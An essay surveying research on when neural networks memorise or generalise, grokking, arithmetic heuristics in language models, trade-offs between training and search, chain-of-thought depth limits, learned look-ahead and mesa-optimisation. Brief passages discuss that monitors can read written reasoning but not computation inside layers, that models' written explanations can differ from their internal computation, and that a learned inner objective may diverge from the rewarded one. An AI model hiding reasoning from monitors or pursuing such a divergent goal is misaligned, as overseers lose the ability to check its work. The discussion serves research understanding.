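Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of training tasks, D, from 4 to 4,096. Transformers trained on few tasks ended up close to the memorising predictor, and those trained on many ended up close to the generalising one. At intermediate values of D, they generalised early in training and later switched to memorising. This is puzzling because the memorising predictor almost always has the lower training loss, so minimising loss alone would not explain why the networks generalise first.

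### When memorising takes over

The explanation Wurgaft and colleagues offer is that simplicity matters most early in training and accuracy matters most later. They express this as the logarithm of the odds that the network memorises:

η = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average training loss is. ΔK is the complexity difference, log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. The exponent 1−α accounts for a network's loss falling more slowly as training continues, so that later steps add less evidence than earlier ones. The network's predicted output is a mixture of the two predictors, with weight 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising one.

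To estimate each K, they compressed the predictor's code and stored data with four standard programs and took the smallest result. That left three free parameters, α, β and γ, which they fitted separately for each combination of task and network settings. They fitted on 80% of the training times and values of D and held out the rest for testing. Over 72 combinations, the mean R² was 0.97 in linear regression, the mean agreement with the transformers' predictions was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn task. A perfect score on each measure is 1.

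Memorising takes over when η reaches zero, which happens at

N* = (ΔK / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

With invented values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 10, N* is 10,000 steps. The weight on memorising rises from 12% at 6,400 steps to 88% at 14,400, so the switch is fairly quick. Doubling ΔK to 20 quadruples N* to 40,000 steps. Halving ΔL as well quadruples it again, to 160,000.

A more varied training set gives the memorising predictor more to store and reduces the benefit of storing it. The delay before memorising takes over should therefore grow faster than the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed this in the urn task by training some networks for up to 10 million steps, although with the two largest sets of tasks memorising took over later than predicted. If the two predictors have almost the same loss, the delay could be longer than any realistic training run, and the network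 would keep generalising.

The close fit to the networks' outputs is impressive for so few parameters, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not inspect the weights. A network whose outputs match the memorising predictor's might store the training tasks as a list or in some quite different form. We can't use Kolmogorov complexity to tell which, because it depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it. The addition table and the column method compute the same function, so their Kolmogorov complexity is the same.

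The compressed size of a predictor's Python code is also a rough guide to how simple that predictor is for a transformer. In three of the classification conditions, the formula failed to predict that networks would memorise a small set of items. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the estimated size of the generalising predictor's code by five.

The formula also needs a list of candidate solutions, and two were enough only because the tasks were simple and the transformers tiny. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) considers four candidates for sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. Each candidate either memorises or generalises, using the frequencies of either single symbols or neighbouring pairs. When there were few training tasks, the network briefly memorised using single symbols before it settled on pairs. Wurgaft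 and colleagues expect their formula to extend to this case, but nobody has a similar list for a language model.

### Why larger networks memorise more

Wider networks in the same experiments kept memorising at levels of variety where narrower ones generalised. The formula represents this with a smaller β, which reduces the penalty on complexity. If the memorising predictor takes 10,000 bits and the generalising one 1,000 (again, invented values), lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces K_M^β − K_G^β from 68 to 24. With α at 0.5 and nothing else changed, memorising then replaces generalising in about an eighth of the time.

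But β comes from fitting the behaviour it is supposed to explain, much like the adjustable limits that Rahnev criticised in models of people. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured the effect of size more independently. They gave small transformers random labels, which no rule can predict, and found that the networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. The time needed to memorise a dataset depended mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill:

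epochs to memorise ≈ 12.07 · e^(11.1 f)

Data that fill half of a network's capacity take about 3,100 epochs (passes through the training data) to memorise. In a network twice as large, the same data fill a quarter of the capacity and take about 190 epochs. Larger networks can therefore store more data and store the same data much faster, so they are more likely to memorise before a rule forms.

More varied data can offset this. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyses a simplified network mathematically and finds that larger versions need more varied training data to reach the same loss on new tasks. But the larger versions also received more complicated inputs, so size was not the only difference.

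### Measuring complexity in the network

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. They measure complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which is roughly the number of parameters a solution really uses. They estimate λ by sampling weights close to the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. λ is low if many changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

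Leaving out smaller terms, the log odds of memorising after n examples are

Δℓ · n − Δλ · log n

Here Δℓ is the memorising solution's advantage in loss, and Δλ is its extra complexity. As in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, loss eventually outweighs complexity. With an invented Δℓ of 0.01 and Δλ of 10, the switch to memorising comes after about 9,100 examples. Doubling Δλ delays it to about 19,800, slightly more than twice as many, whereas the number quadrupled in the earlier example.

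Carroll and colleagues tested the direction of the effects but not their exact size. Their transformers memorised when trained on 128 or fewer regression tasks and generalised when trained on 362 or more. The measured λ of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the λ of the generalising networks at about the point where temporary generalisation began, as the theory predicts. However, it stopped rising beyond 32 tasks, which suggests that the networks only partly memorised the larger sets of tasks.

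This approach measures complexity in the network itself, so it reveals more about internal structure than the size of a compressed file does. But the formula describes Bayesian inference, and Carroll and colleagues can only suggest that gradient descent behaves similarly. According to the formula, networks should always memorise eventually, but above the threshold their networks never switched to memorising. Wurgaft and colleagues found that similar networks were still drifting towards memorising when training stopped, so longer training might have produced the switch.

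### Grokking

In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues discovered a switch in the opposite direction, from memorising to generalising, which they called grokking. They trained networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 100 + 20 = 7 modulo 113. The networks soon answered every training example correctly but did poorly on new ones. After much more training, they answered the new ones correctly too.

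Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explained this as competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. With weight decay, training minimises

total loss = loss on answers + (c/2) · (sum of squared weights)

A network lowers its prediction loss by giving the right answers higher scores, but this normally takes larger weights, which raises the penalty on weight size. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Grokking happens when the generalising circuit is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. The memorising circuit forms first, and then training gradually shifts weight to the generalising one.

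Whether a network switches from memorising to generalising or the reverse depends on which solution forms first and which has the lower total loss. In Wurgaft and colleagues' middle range, the generalising solution formed first but the memorising one had the lower loss. In grokking, both solutions fit the training examples perfectly, so the penalty on weights determines which has the lower total loss.

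The amount of data matters because a memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a generalising circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues confirmed that networks trained on random labels needed larger weights as the dataset grew, and that generalising networks didn't. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, which led to two new predictions. First, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a dataset well below the critical size. It did, and the dataset size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of weight decay. Second, a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of the two circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs did finish with middling accuracy on new examples, 83% in one case.

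These predictions are strong evidence for the explanation because nobody had reported either behaviour before. But the explanation relies on weight decay, and grokking can happen without it, as Varma and colleagues acknowledged. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) describes networks that grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay while their weights kept growing. Varma and colleagues had suggested that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias towards generalising circuits. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but it makes the theory harder to test because there is no agreed way to measure this bias.

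Later experiments still show that weight decay has a large effect. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), no network grokked with a weight decay of 0.01 or less, all did between 0.1 and 1, and few or none did at 2 and above. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that removing weight decay after grokking lowered accuracy by only 0.009, and concludes that weight decay compresses the solution but doesn't drive generalisation. That test began after the network had generalised, so it can't show whether weight decay helped it generalise. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) found that networks without weight decay could generalise and then lose that ability much later in training, while a small amount of weight decay kept it nearly intact.

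The rule for updating weights can matter as much as weight decay. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), networks trained with sign-SGD, which uses the direction of each slope but not its steepness, memorised the training data and got every new example wrong, even with weight decay. Someone who knew only the network's size, data and weight decay would not have predicted this.

Song and Ye directly tested how a network's size affects grokking, and found that only networks considerably larger than needed to store the answers memorised first and generalised later. For division modulo 113, with half of the examples used for training, storing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters. Networks slightly smaller than this learned the rule, and many with more than enough capacity also learned it straight away.

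Speed was a better predictor of the size at which grokking began. For each network size, Song and Ye measured how long the network took to memorise random labels and to learn division. Memorising sped up more with size, and grokking began near the size at which the two times were equal. Across ten versions of the task, this size predicted the order of the sizes at which grokking began almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.988, although it was typically about 48% too high. So having too few parameters can rule out memorising, but having enough doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the memorising solution first.

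### Arithmetic in language models

In their explanation, Varma and colleagues assumed that circuits either memorise or generalise, but they warned that realistic training would produce many circuits in between. The heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in language models fit this description. When a model computes 226 − 68, for example, one neuron raises the scores of all answers between 150 and 180. Many other neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158, which ends up the highest.

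About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to a heuristic. Disabling all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Other heuristics covered the same problems, which kept accuracy from falling to zero.

The heuristics did not replace an earlier mechanism either. In one model with saved versions from throughout training, they accounted for most of its arithmetic performance from the first version that was good at arithmetic, 23,000 steps into a run of 143,000. This is possibly because each heuristic is simple and reduces the loss by itself, so gradient descent can add them one at a time, whereas the column method is useful only once several parts work together. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this explanation.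 They note that their models process a number such as 226 as a single token, which hides the digits that the column method needs, so models that process one digit at a time might learn something different.

Other researchers see an algorithm in similar models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They proposed that the models add by rotating one number's point by an amount that depends on the other number. Changing the helix changed the models' answers. The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could also model individual neurons' inputs with the helix. The accounts differ on whether a common procedure underlies the separate patterns. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes the research as divided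 between heuristics and more structured mechanisms.

Finding the steps of an algorithm in a network's activations does not prove that the network uses them to produce its answer. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) examines a small transformer trained to convert a number to another base and output one digit of the result. The activations contained quantities that looked like steps in the usual method, but interventions showed that the network formed its answer from other information.

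Newer studies also find heuristics, but show that they can be less narrow than they first appeared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same problems written as equations, word problems and Python code. A core group of neurons handled all three formats, and each neuron usually followed the same kind of heuristic in each. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including over 97% in addition and subtraction. The models had therefore learned heuristics that worked across formats, even though their method for the numbers remained a collection of special cases.

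*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the finding to comparisons between measurements. It tests which of several explanations best predicts a model's answers and how those answers change under intervention. This doesn't rule out the model also doing some exact computation alongside the heuristics.

Nikankin and colleagues found similar heuristics in Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so making the model almost nine times larger did not replace them with a rule. Naganna and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Both studies required the answer as a single token. A model that can write out its working can take more sequential steps, and it might write out the column method even if its neurons rely on heuristics for each step.

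## When do limits on time favour search over ready-made responses?

A model that writes out its working can use a longer method, but it answers more slowly than a model that gives a good response it learned in training. Developers can therefore use computation in training, where it improves all later responses, or at the time of use, to search for a good answer to one case. The better choice depends on how often similar cases come up, how long the system has, and how easy it is to recognise a good answer.

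### The exchange rate between training and search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a network suggests moves and a separate program, written by the designers, searches through the positions those moves could lead to. On a 9 × 9 board, using ten times as much computation in training reduced the search needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about 15. The trade-off ended once the search covered only a single position, because it could not be reduced further.

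Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to find a good move for one position, while training has to improve moves across all positions. But once a network has learned a good move, it can reuse it in every later game. AlphaZero also turns search into stored responses. Its search finds better moves than the network suggests, and training then teaches the network to suggest those moves.

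Jones's rate implies that the best balance depends on how much people use the system. Suppose training takes T units of computation, and each of n uses takes s units of search. At constant strength, s falls in proportion to T^(−1.18), because 10^1.18 is about 15. The total, T + n·s, is lowest when

T = 1.18 · n · s

Training should then take about 54% of all the computation. If people use the system 100 times as often, it is best to train it with about 8 times as much computation and search about a twelfth as much on each use. So if the same rate holds outside Hex, more heavily used systems should rely more on stored responses and less on search.

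The rate is less certain for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of about 14. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of computation, since smaller models use less computation per token. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond a certain amount of reasoning, so longer reasoning can make up for only a limited shortage of training.

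The rate looks quite different for reinforcement learning alone. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that raising a typical score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much reasoning at the time of use, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He bases this estimate on the slopes of a few charts published by OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation, objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data are thin and that better training methods can more than double such a slope. It agrees that for tasks a model can already do with enough reasoning, more reasoning is often the more efficient choice.

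Developers also turn search into stored responses in language models. Once a large model can produce good reasoning, they can train a smaller one to imitate it. Epoch AI gives this as one reason the price of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. One OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and another needed about 5 million that December. A task that takes a long search when models first manage it may take little or none a few years later, so the amount of search in today's systems is a poor guide to how much later systems will do.

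### Planning for many attempts

A developer who expects a system to make many attempts at each problem should also train a different network. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out the best network for a fixed training budget and a fixed budget at the time of use:

6ND ≤ training budget, and 2Nk ≤ budget for use

A budget of 140 billion operations per token is enough for one pass through a model with 70 billion parameters, or 70 passes through a model with 1 billion parameters. If the small model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 70 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^70, or 97%.

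Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is close to the best ratio when only training computation matters. When the computation for repeated attempts was also counted, the best models were much smaller and trained on far more text. Roberts and colleagues confirmed this by training such models, though all of them had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple. In the experiments on memorising, small transformers were less likely to store answers when they had fewer parameters or more data. If the same is true here, planning to spend more computation on search would also affect which mechanisms form inside the network. This is still a guess, because Roberts and colleagues measured only accuracy.

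The 97% figure applies only if someone can pick out the right answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a scoring system chooses among several candidate answers. In this model, spending computation on more candidates worked better than spending it on more training when the scoring system was good and the task was easy enough, but the advantage shrank as the task became harder. Search is therefore more promising for a mathematics problem with a checkable answer than for a business plan that nobody can evaluate for years.

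### Shortcuts in a network of fixed depth

All these trade-offs concern how much search to run around a network. Time also limits the computation inside it, because a transformer's fixed depth allows only so many operations in a row for each token. A 12-layer network can't update a running record 1,000 times in one pass, but it might reach the same answer by doing many operations at once.

A simple example is parity, the task of finding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. For the sequence 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0, the obvious method is to keep a running record that flips at every one, which gives odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even, even, even. A second method combines neighbours. The four pairs are odd, even, odd and even, so the two halves are both odd and the whole is even. A third method counts all the ones and looks up whether the total, 4, is even.

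| Method | Rounds for 8 symbols | Rounds for 1,000 symbols | What the network must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 8 | 1,000 | One rule for updating the record |
| Combining neighbours | 3 | 10 | One rule for combining two results |
| Counting | 1 | 1 | Whether each possible count is even (9 entries for 8 symbols, 1,001 for 1,000) |

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can use shortcuts like these for any process with a finite number of states. The number of layers needed grows at most with the logarithm of the sequence's length, and for many processes it doesn't grow at all. They also trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 such processes, using sequences of 100 symbols. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs was over 99% accurate on every process, so gradient descent could find shortcuts too.

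For parity, the errors suggested that the networks were counting. Accuracy fell when the test sequences had numbers of ones that were rare in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. A network that counts the ones and then looks up whether the total is even should fail this way. A million random sequences of 100 symbols will almost certainly include none with 80 or more ones, so a network trained on them never learns whether 80 is even. A recurrent network, which can update its record at each symbol, made no errors on the same tests. Liu and colleagues didn't trace the transformers' full mechanism, but the depth limit predicted both a shortcut and the kind of case where it would fail.

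Some processes probably have no shortcut of fixed depth. The standard example is tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on this task and looked for signs of several possible algorithms. A model that worked step by step would account for one more shuffle with each layer, while one that combined neighbouring shuffles would double the number covered with each layer, so ten layers could cover about 1,000.

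Some models showed the doubling pattern, while others combined a heuristic with an algorithm. The second group first computed whether the shuffles amounted to an odd or even number of swaps, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders, and then combined neighbours to find the right order among the rest. The researchers found no sign of the step-by-step method, even in models with enough layers for it. Chance largely determined which of the two methods a model learned, although an extra training task could steer it towards either. The method that began with the heuristic was sometimes much less reliable on long sequences. So limited depth favoured shortcuts here too, but it didn't determine which shortcut a model learned.

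### What written reasoning changes

A model that writes out its reasoning can build on earlier results, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that T written steps let a transformer of fixed depth compute anything that a circuit of T simple logical operations can. In their experiments, a single layer was enough to solve parity without written steps. But for tracking shuffles and two other tasks that seem to need many steps in a row, transformers without written steps needed many layers or failed, while shallow ones with written steps succeeded.

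*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that writing out intermediate steps only slightly extends what a transformer can compute if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and extends it more if the number grows in proportion to the length. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between 10 steps and 1,000.

Written steps can also make a method easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder form of parity, in which only some symbols count and the network has to find out which. Learning this from final answers alone takes many rounds of training, but their one-layer transformer could learn it in a single update when the training data also included the correct intermediate results.

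Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down each intermediate state and to pay more attention to recent tokens. The transformers then learned the step-by-step method instead of the shortcuts, and their accuracy stayed perfect on longer sequences and unusual counts. This is good evidence that a limit on sequential steps had favoured the shortcuts, but it isn't a clean test, because the new training also showed the transformers the intermediate answers.

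How much large models can do without writing out their reasoning is an open question. It matters because someone who monitors a model can read its written reasoning but can't easily see what it works out in its layers. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a task models can complete with no written reasoning. Epoch AI notes that this ability appears to be growing exponentially, but apparently not because of reinforcement learning, which mostly helps models use longer outputs.

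### Look-ahead that nobody built in

A network with enough layers can also fit some search into a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the search program that normally uses it. The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. The researchers gave it puzzles and replaced its activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly different position. The activations at the square where the player's second move would end were often unusually important to the choice of the first move.

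Some attention heads carried information from that later square back to the square of the first move, and blocking this route weakened the network's preference for the right move. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple decoder could also predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy, which is look-ahead of three moves, counting the opponent's reply. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves in some positions, and of the network considering more than one line. The extent varied a lot between positions, so the evidence supports some search in a single pass but not a general procedure for searching every position.

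A recurrent network can run the same layers repeatedly, so its depth is less of an obstacle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a recurrent network with no built-in search or simulator that was trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. For each square, they decoded from the network's activations the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these directions formed a plan for the rest of the level. When a level had a short route and a long one, adding the representations of the directions for the long route to the activations usually made the network take that route.

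The network built its plan over repeated passes, extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets, and revising those that didn't work. It also solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra time before its first move. This benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the plans.

The 2024 study of a similar Sokoban network had found no mechanism for weighing one plan against another. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque et al., 2025), a later analysis by some of the same researchers, found one. Certain groups of activations represent movement in each direction, and certain weights extend these movements into paths. The strength of the activations works like an estimate of how good a path is, and determines which competing path survives. This is much stronger evidence for search, although the network handles each box separately, while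 an ordinary search program would represent whole future positions.

The earlier study also found that in difficult levels the network sometimes moved in cycles before committing to a plan, which gave it more passes to work one out. Training penalized every move, so the extra passes were worthwhile only if they led to a better solution.

Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) studied the choice between acting immediately and planning first in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*. Their recurrent network moved through small mazes to reach a goal as many times as possible before time ran out. At each step it could either move or imagine a series of moves. Imagining a series took about a third as long as one real step. The network learned without instruction to imagine routes when that was likely to save time, and it paused longer when the goal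 was further away, much as people did in the same task. When an imagined route reached the goal, the network usually became more likely to follow it.

The experiment shows that a network can learn when an available search is worth the time it takes. It doesn't show that a time limit produces search, because the researchers had built in the ability to imagine a route. The two Sokoban analyses are better evidence that search can form without being built in, but neither compared networks trained under different time limits. We therefore know that training can produce search, but we don't yet know how much more likely a particular time limit makes it.

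### How reasoning models choose a method

A reasoning model has to choose how to search as well as how long. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) tested whether models adapt their method to a problem's size. Each of the 3,000 problems had 3 to 16 on/off switches and a record of several trials. The model had to find the two switches that controlled an output, given the rule that connected them. It could test pairs of switches one at a time against all the trials, or go through the trials and eliminate every pair that didn't fit. The first method needs less memory, while the second can narrow the choice quickly.

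Two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models mostly tested pairs when there were few switches, and used elimination more as the number grew. The exceptions were problems that used the XOR rule, under which the output is on when exactly one of the two switches is on, or the opposite rule. On these problems, the DeepSeek models used elimination less than on others, and the Qwen models almost never used it. Hu and colleagues say that none of the models had an explicit reward for saving computation, and conclude that resource-rational behaviour emerges by itself when models reason at length.

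Part of their explanation is that an XOR trial eliminates fewer pairs, but a calculation suggests otherwise. Suppose there are 16 switches, so 120 pairs, and 8 switches are on in a trial. Under the AND rule, which needs both switches to be on, 28 pairs remain if the output is on and 92 if it is off. Under XOR, 64 or 56 remain. If every pair is equally likely initially, an average of 77 pairs remain after an AND trial and only 60 after an XOR trial. The difficulty with XOR is more likely to be keeping track of the remaining pairs. A positive AND trial eliminates eight switches, while an XOR trial eliminates pairs without eliminating any one switch, so the model has to remember a long list. That difficulty would still fit a theory based on limited memory.

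The measurements are a bigger problem for the conclusion. Another language model classified each method from the written reasoning, and its labels matched human labels in 86 of 100 test cases. Even a correct label describes only what a model wrote, which can differ from what it computed. For example, Claude explained its addition as carrying the one, but its internal calculation was quite different.

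Problem size also left most of the choice of method unexplained. The best statistical model used the number of pairs, the number of trials and their interaction, and had a pseudo R² of 0.16, where 0 means no better than ignoring problem size. The number of pairs alone gave 0.147. Pseudo R² is not a percentage of variation explained and tends to be lower than an ordinary R², but 0.16 is still weak evidence that the choice of method was optimal. Hu and colleagues also did not calculate the best method for each problem. The AI models could have learned from human text to eliminate options on large problems, without comparing the methods' benefits and resource use.

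Longer reasoning on larger problems isn't decisive evidence, because a fixed procedure also takes longer when there are more pairs to test. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the length could reflect difficulty keeping track of information rather than a deliberate use of resources. Their results do support the benefit of written steps. DeepSeek's reasoning model was almost always right, while a DeepSeek model that had to answer directly soon fell to chance or below as the number of switches grew.

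A better test would change the price of reasoning and leave the problems the same. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a 2024 experiment by De Sabbata and colleagues that trained models with the reward

log P(right answer with reasoning) − log P(right answer without it) − γ · (number of tokens)

where γ is the penalty per token. With γ at 0.001, reasoning that raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 80% is worth up to 1,386 tokens, while reasoning that raises it from 90% to 95% is worth only 54. The trained models wrote less on easy problems and more on hard ones. The penalty was part of the training, so this is clearer evidence that a limit on time changes how much a model reasons, although it doesn't show a change in the method.

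Oh and Gobet also report that models seldom recover from a poor initial approach, and lose nearly 20% of their accuracy as a result. This is hard to reconcile with a good choice of method, because a system that weighed its methods well would notice the problem and switch.

### When search is worth its time

Search should be most useful when cases are too varied to store, there is time to compare options, and a good result is easy to recognise. Stored responses should be most useful for common cases with short deadlines. For example, arithmetic with small numbers comes up so often in text that a large collection of heuristics may be worth storing.

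For most hard tasks, combining search with ready-made responses should work better than using either alone, because the responses guide the search. On an empty 9 × 9 Hex board, there are about 40 million possible sequences of four moves. If a network picks out three good moves at each turn, only 81 sequences remain. People may benefit from combining fast and slow thinking for a similar reason. Search and ready-made responses can share the same parts of a system, since Leela's network uses the same layers to look ahead and to recognise familiar patterns.

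Time limits also affect where search should occur. A single pass through a network can do many computations in parallel but few in sequence, which suits short look-ahead and shortcuts. Longer searches need a recurrent network, written reasoning or an outside program. A forecast based only on a network's layers would therefore miss most of the search that a reasoning model can do.

Search by itself also doesn't show that a system has a stable goal. A search has to rate outcomes, but the rating may apply only to the current task. The Hex program looks for a win because its designers wrote the rules of winning into it. A reasoning model can look for two switches in one conversation and a mistake in a contract in the next, and drop each aim when the task ends.

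## Do limits favour an explicit goal inside the system?

A reasoning model can drop its aim at the end of each task, but many researchers expect more capable systems to develop lasting goals. One reason is that a goal seems to be an economical way of handling many different situations. The argument goes like this:

1. Capable systems face very varied tasks.
2. Learning a separate response for every situation would take too much memory and training.
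3. The most compact alternative is a general method that searches for ways to achieve a represented goal.
4. Training under limits therefore tends to produce systems that contain such a goal.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They used the term "mesa-optimiser" for a trained system that searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They expected mesa-optimisers to be more likely when tasks are varied and when training is biased towards compact solutions. They worried that the objective inside the system could differ from the one its developers rewarded, because training only evaluates behaviour.

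### How much would a goal save?

Wentworth (2021), in *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, restates the argument as a question of when the optimising happens. Training can fix one choice that has to work in every situation the system will meet, or it can leave the system to choose during use, based on what it has just observed. Choosing during use works better if the best choice varies a lot and observations reveal what it is.

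Suppose one strategy out of 1,000 works in each situation, so recording the right one takes about 10 bits. Storing the right choice for a million kinds of situation would take about 10 million bits, while a search procedure stays the same length however many situations there are.

But 10 million bits is not much for a large network. At the storage rate that Song and Ye measured in small transformers, a model with 100 billion parameters would have room for nearly 8 billion ten-bit choices, ignoring the space it needs to recognise each situation. So a shortage of memory is a weak reason to expect a large model to search. A shortage of training data is a stronger reason, because a model can't store the right response to a situation its training didn't cover.

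Heuristics also save space, since one heuristic can cover many situations. Suppose a search method takes a million bits, including its goal and its knowledge of the world, and each stored response takes 10 bits. Search is shorter if there are more than 100,000 situations. But if each 10-bit heuristic covers 100 situations, search is shorter only above 10 million. The argument for search therefore depends on how well heuristics generalise. The arithmetic heuristics in language models turned out to work across equations, word problems and code.

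Even where resource limits favour search, it's unclear what kind of goal the search would use. A search needs some way to rate its options, but the user's instructions can supply one for each task. Compactness would favour a permanent goal over a replaceable one only if some aim helped in nearly all of the system's training tasks.

Wentworth expects large systems that evolve in complex environments to have separate parts for goals, world models and search, but presents this as a conjecture that still needs a theorem. The theorem would have to be about designs that a selection process can find. Wentworth suggests looking for optima that are "broad", meaning that small changes to the parameters do little harm, and "robust", meaning that small changes to the environment do little harm.

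One of Wentworth's arguments is that modular designs are broad. It uses the second derivatives of performance f with respect to two parameters, combined in the determinant

(∂²f/∂θ₁²)(∂²f/∂θ₂²) − (∂²f/∂θ₁∂θ₂)²

The last term measures how much the parameters interact, and it is small when they belong to different modules. Wentworth concludes that less interaction makes the optimum broader, but the calculation seems to imply the opposite. If the first two derivatives both have size 1, the determinant is 1 with no interaction and 0.36 with an interaction of 0.8. A smaller determinant means a larger region of nearly optimal settings, in this case about 67% larger. Wentworth also argues that many parameters inside a module can change freely as long as what the module passes to the others stays the same. This argument avoids the problem, but it still wouldn't show that one of the modules holds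 a goal.

### What the world-model theorem proves

*General agents contain world models* proves a result about one part of this question, the knowledge that a goal-directed system would use. It considers agents that receive a goal, look at what has happened so far and choose an action. The simplest goals are to bring about a certain state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are chains of these, or a choice between chains. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

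The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities that govern the environment don't change, and the agent always has at least two possible actions.
- The agent sees the full state of the environment and doesn't choose at random.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

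Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who knows only how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate an estimate of P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when the goal depth n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one (δ = 0.9), the error is also at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle goals of depth 1,001. But an agent may know almost nothing about rare events. If P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself.

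In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. The agent could aim for the door to open at most k times in 100 pulls, or more than k times. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, its choices imply that the lever works about 70% of the time.

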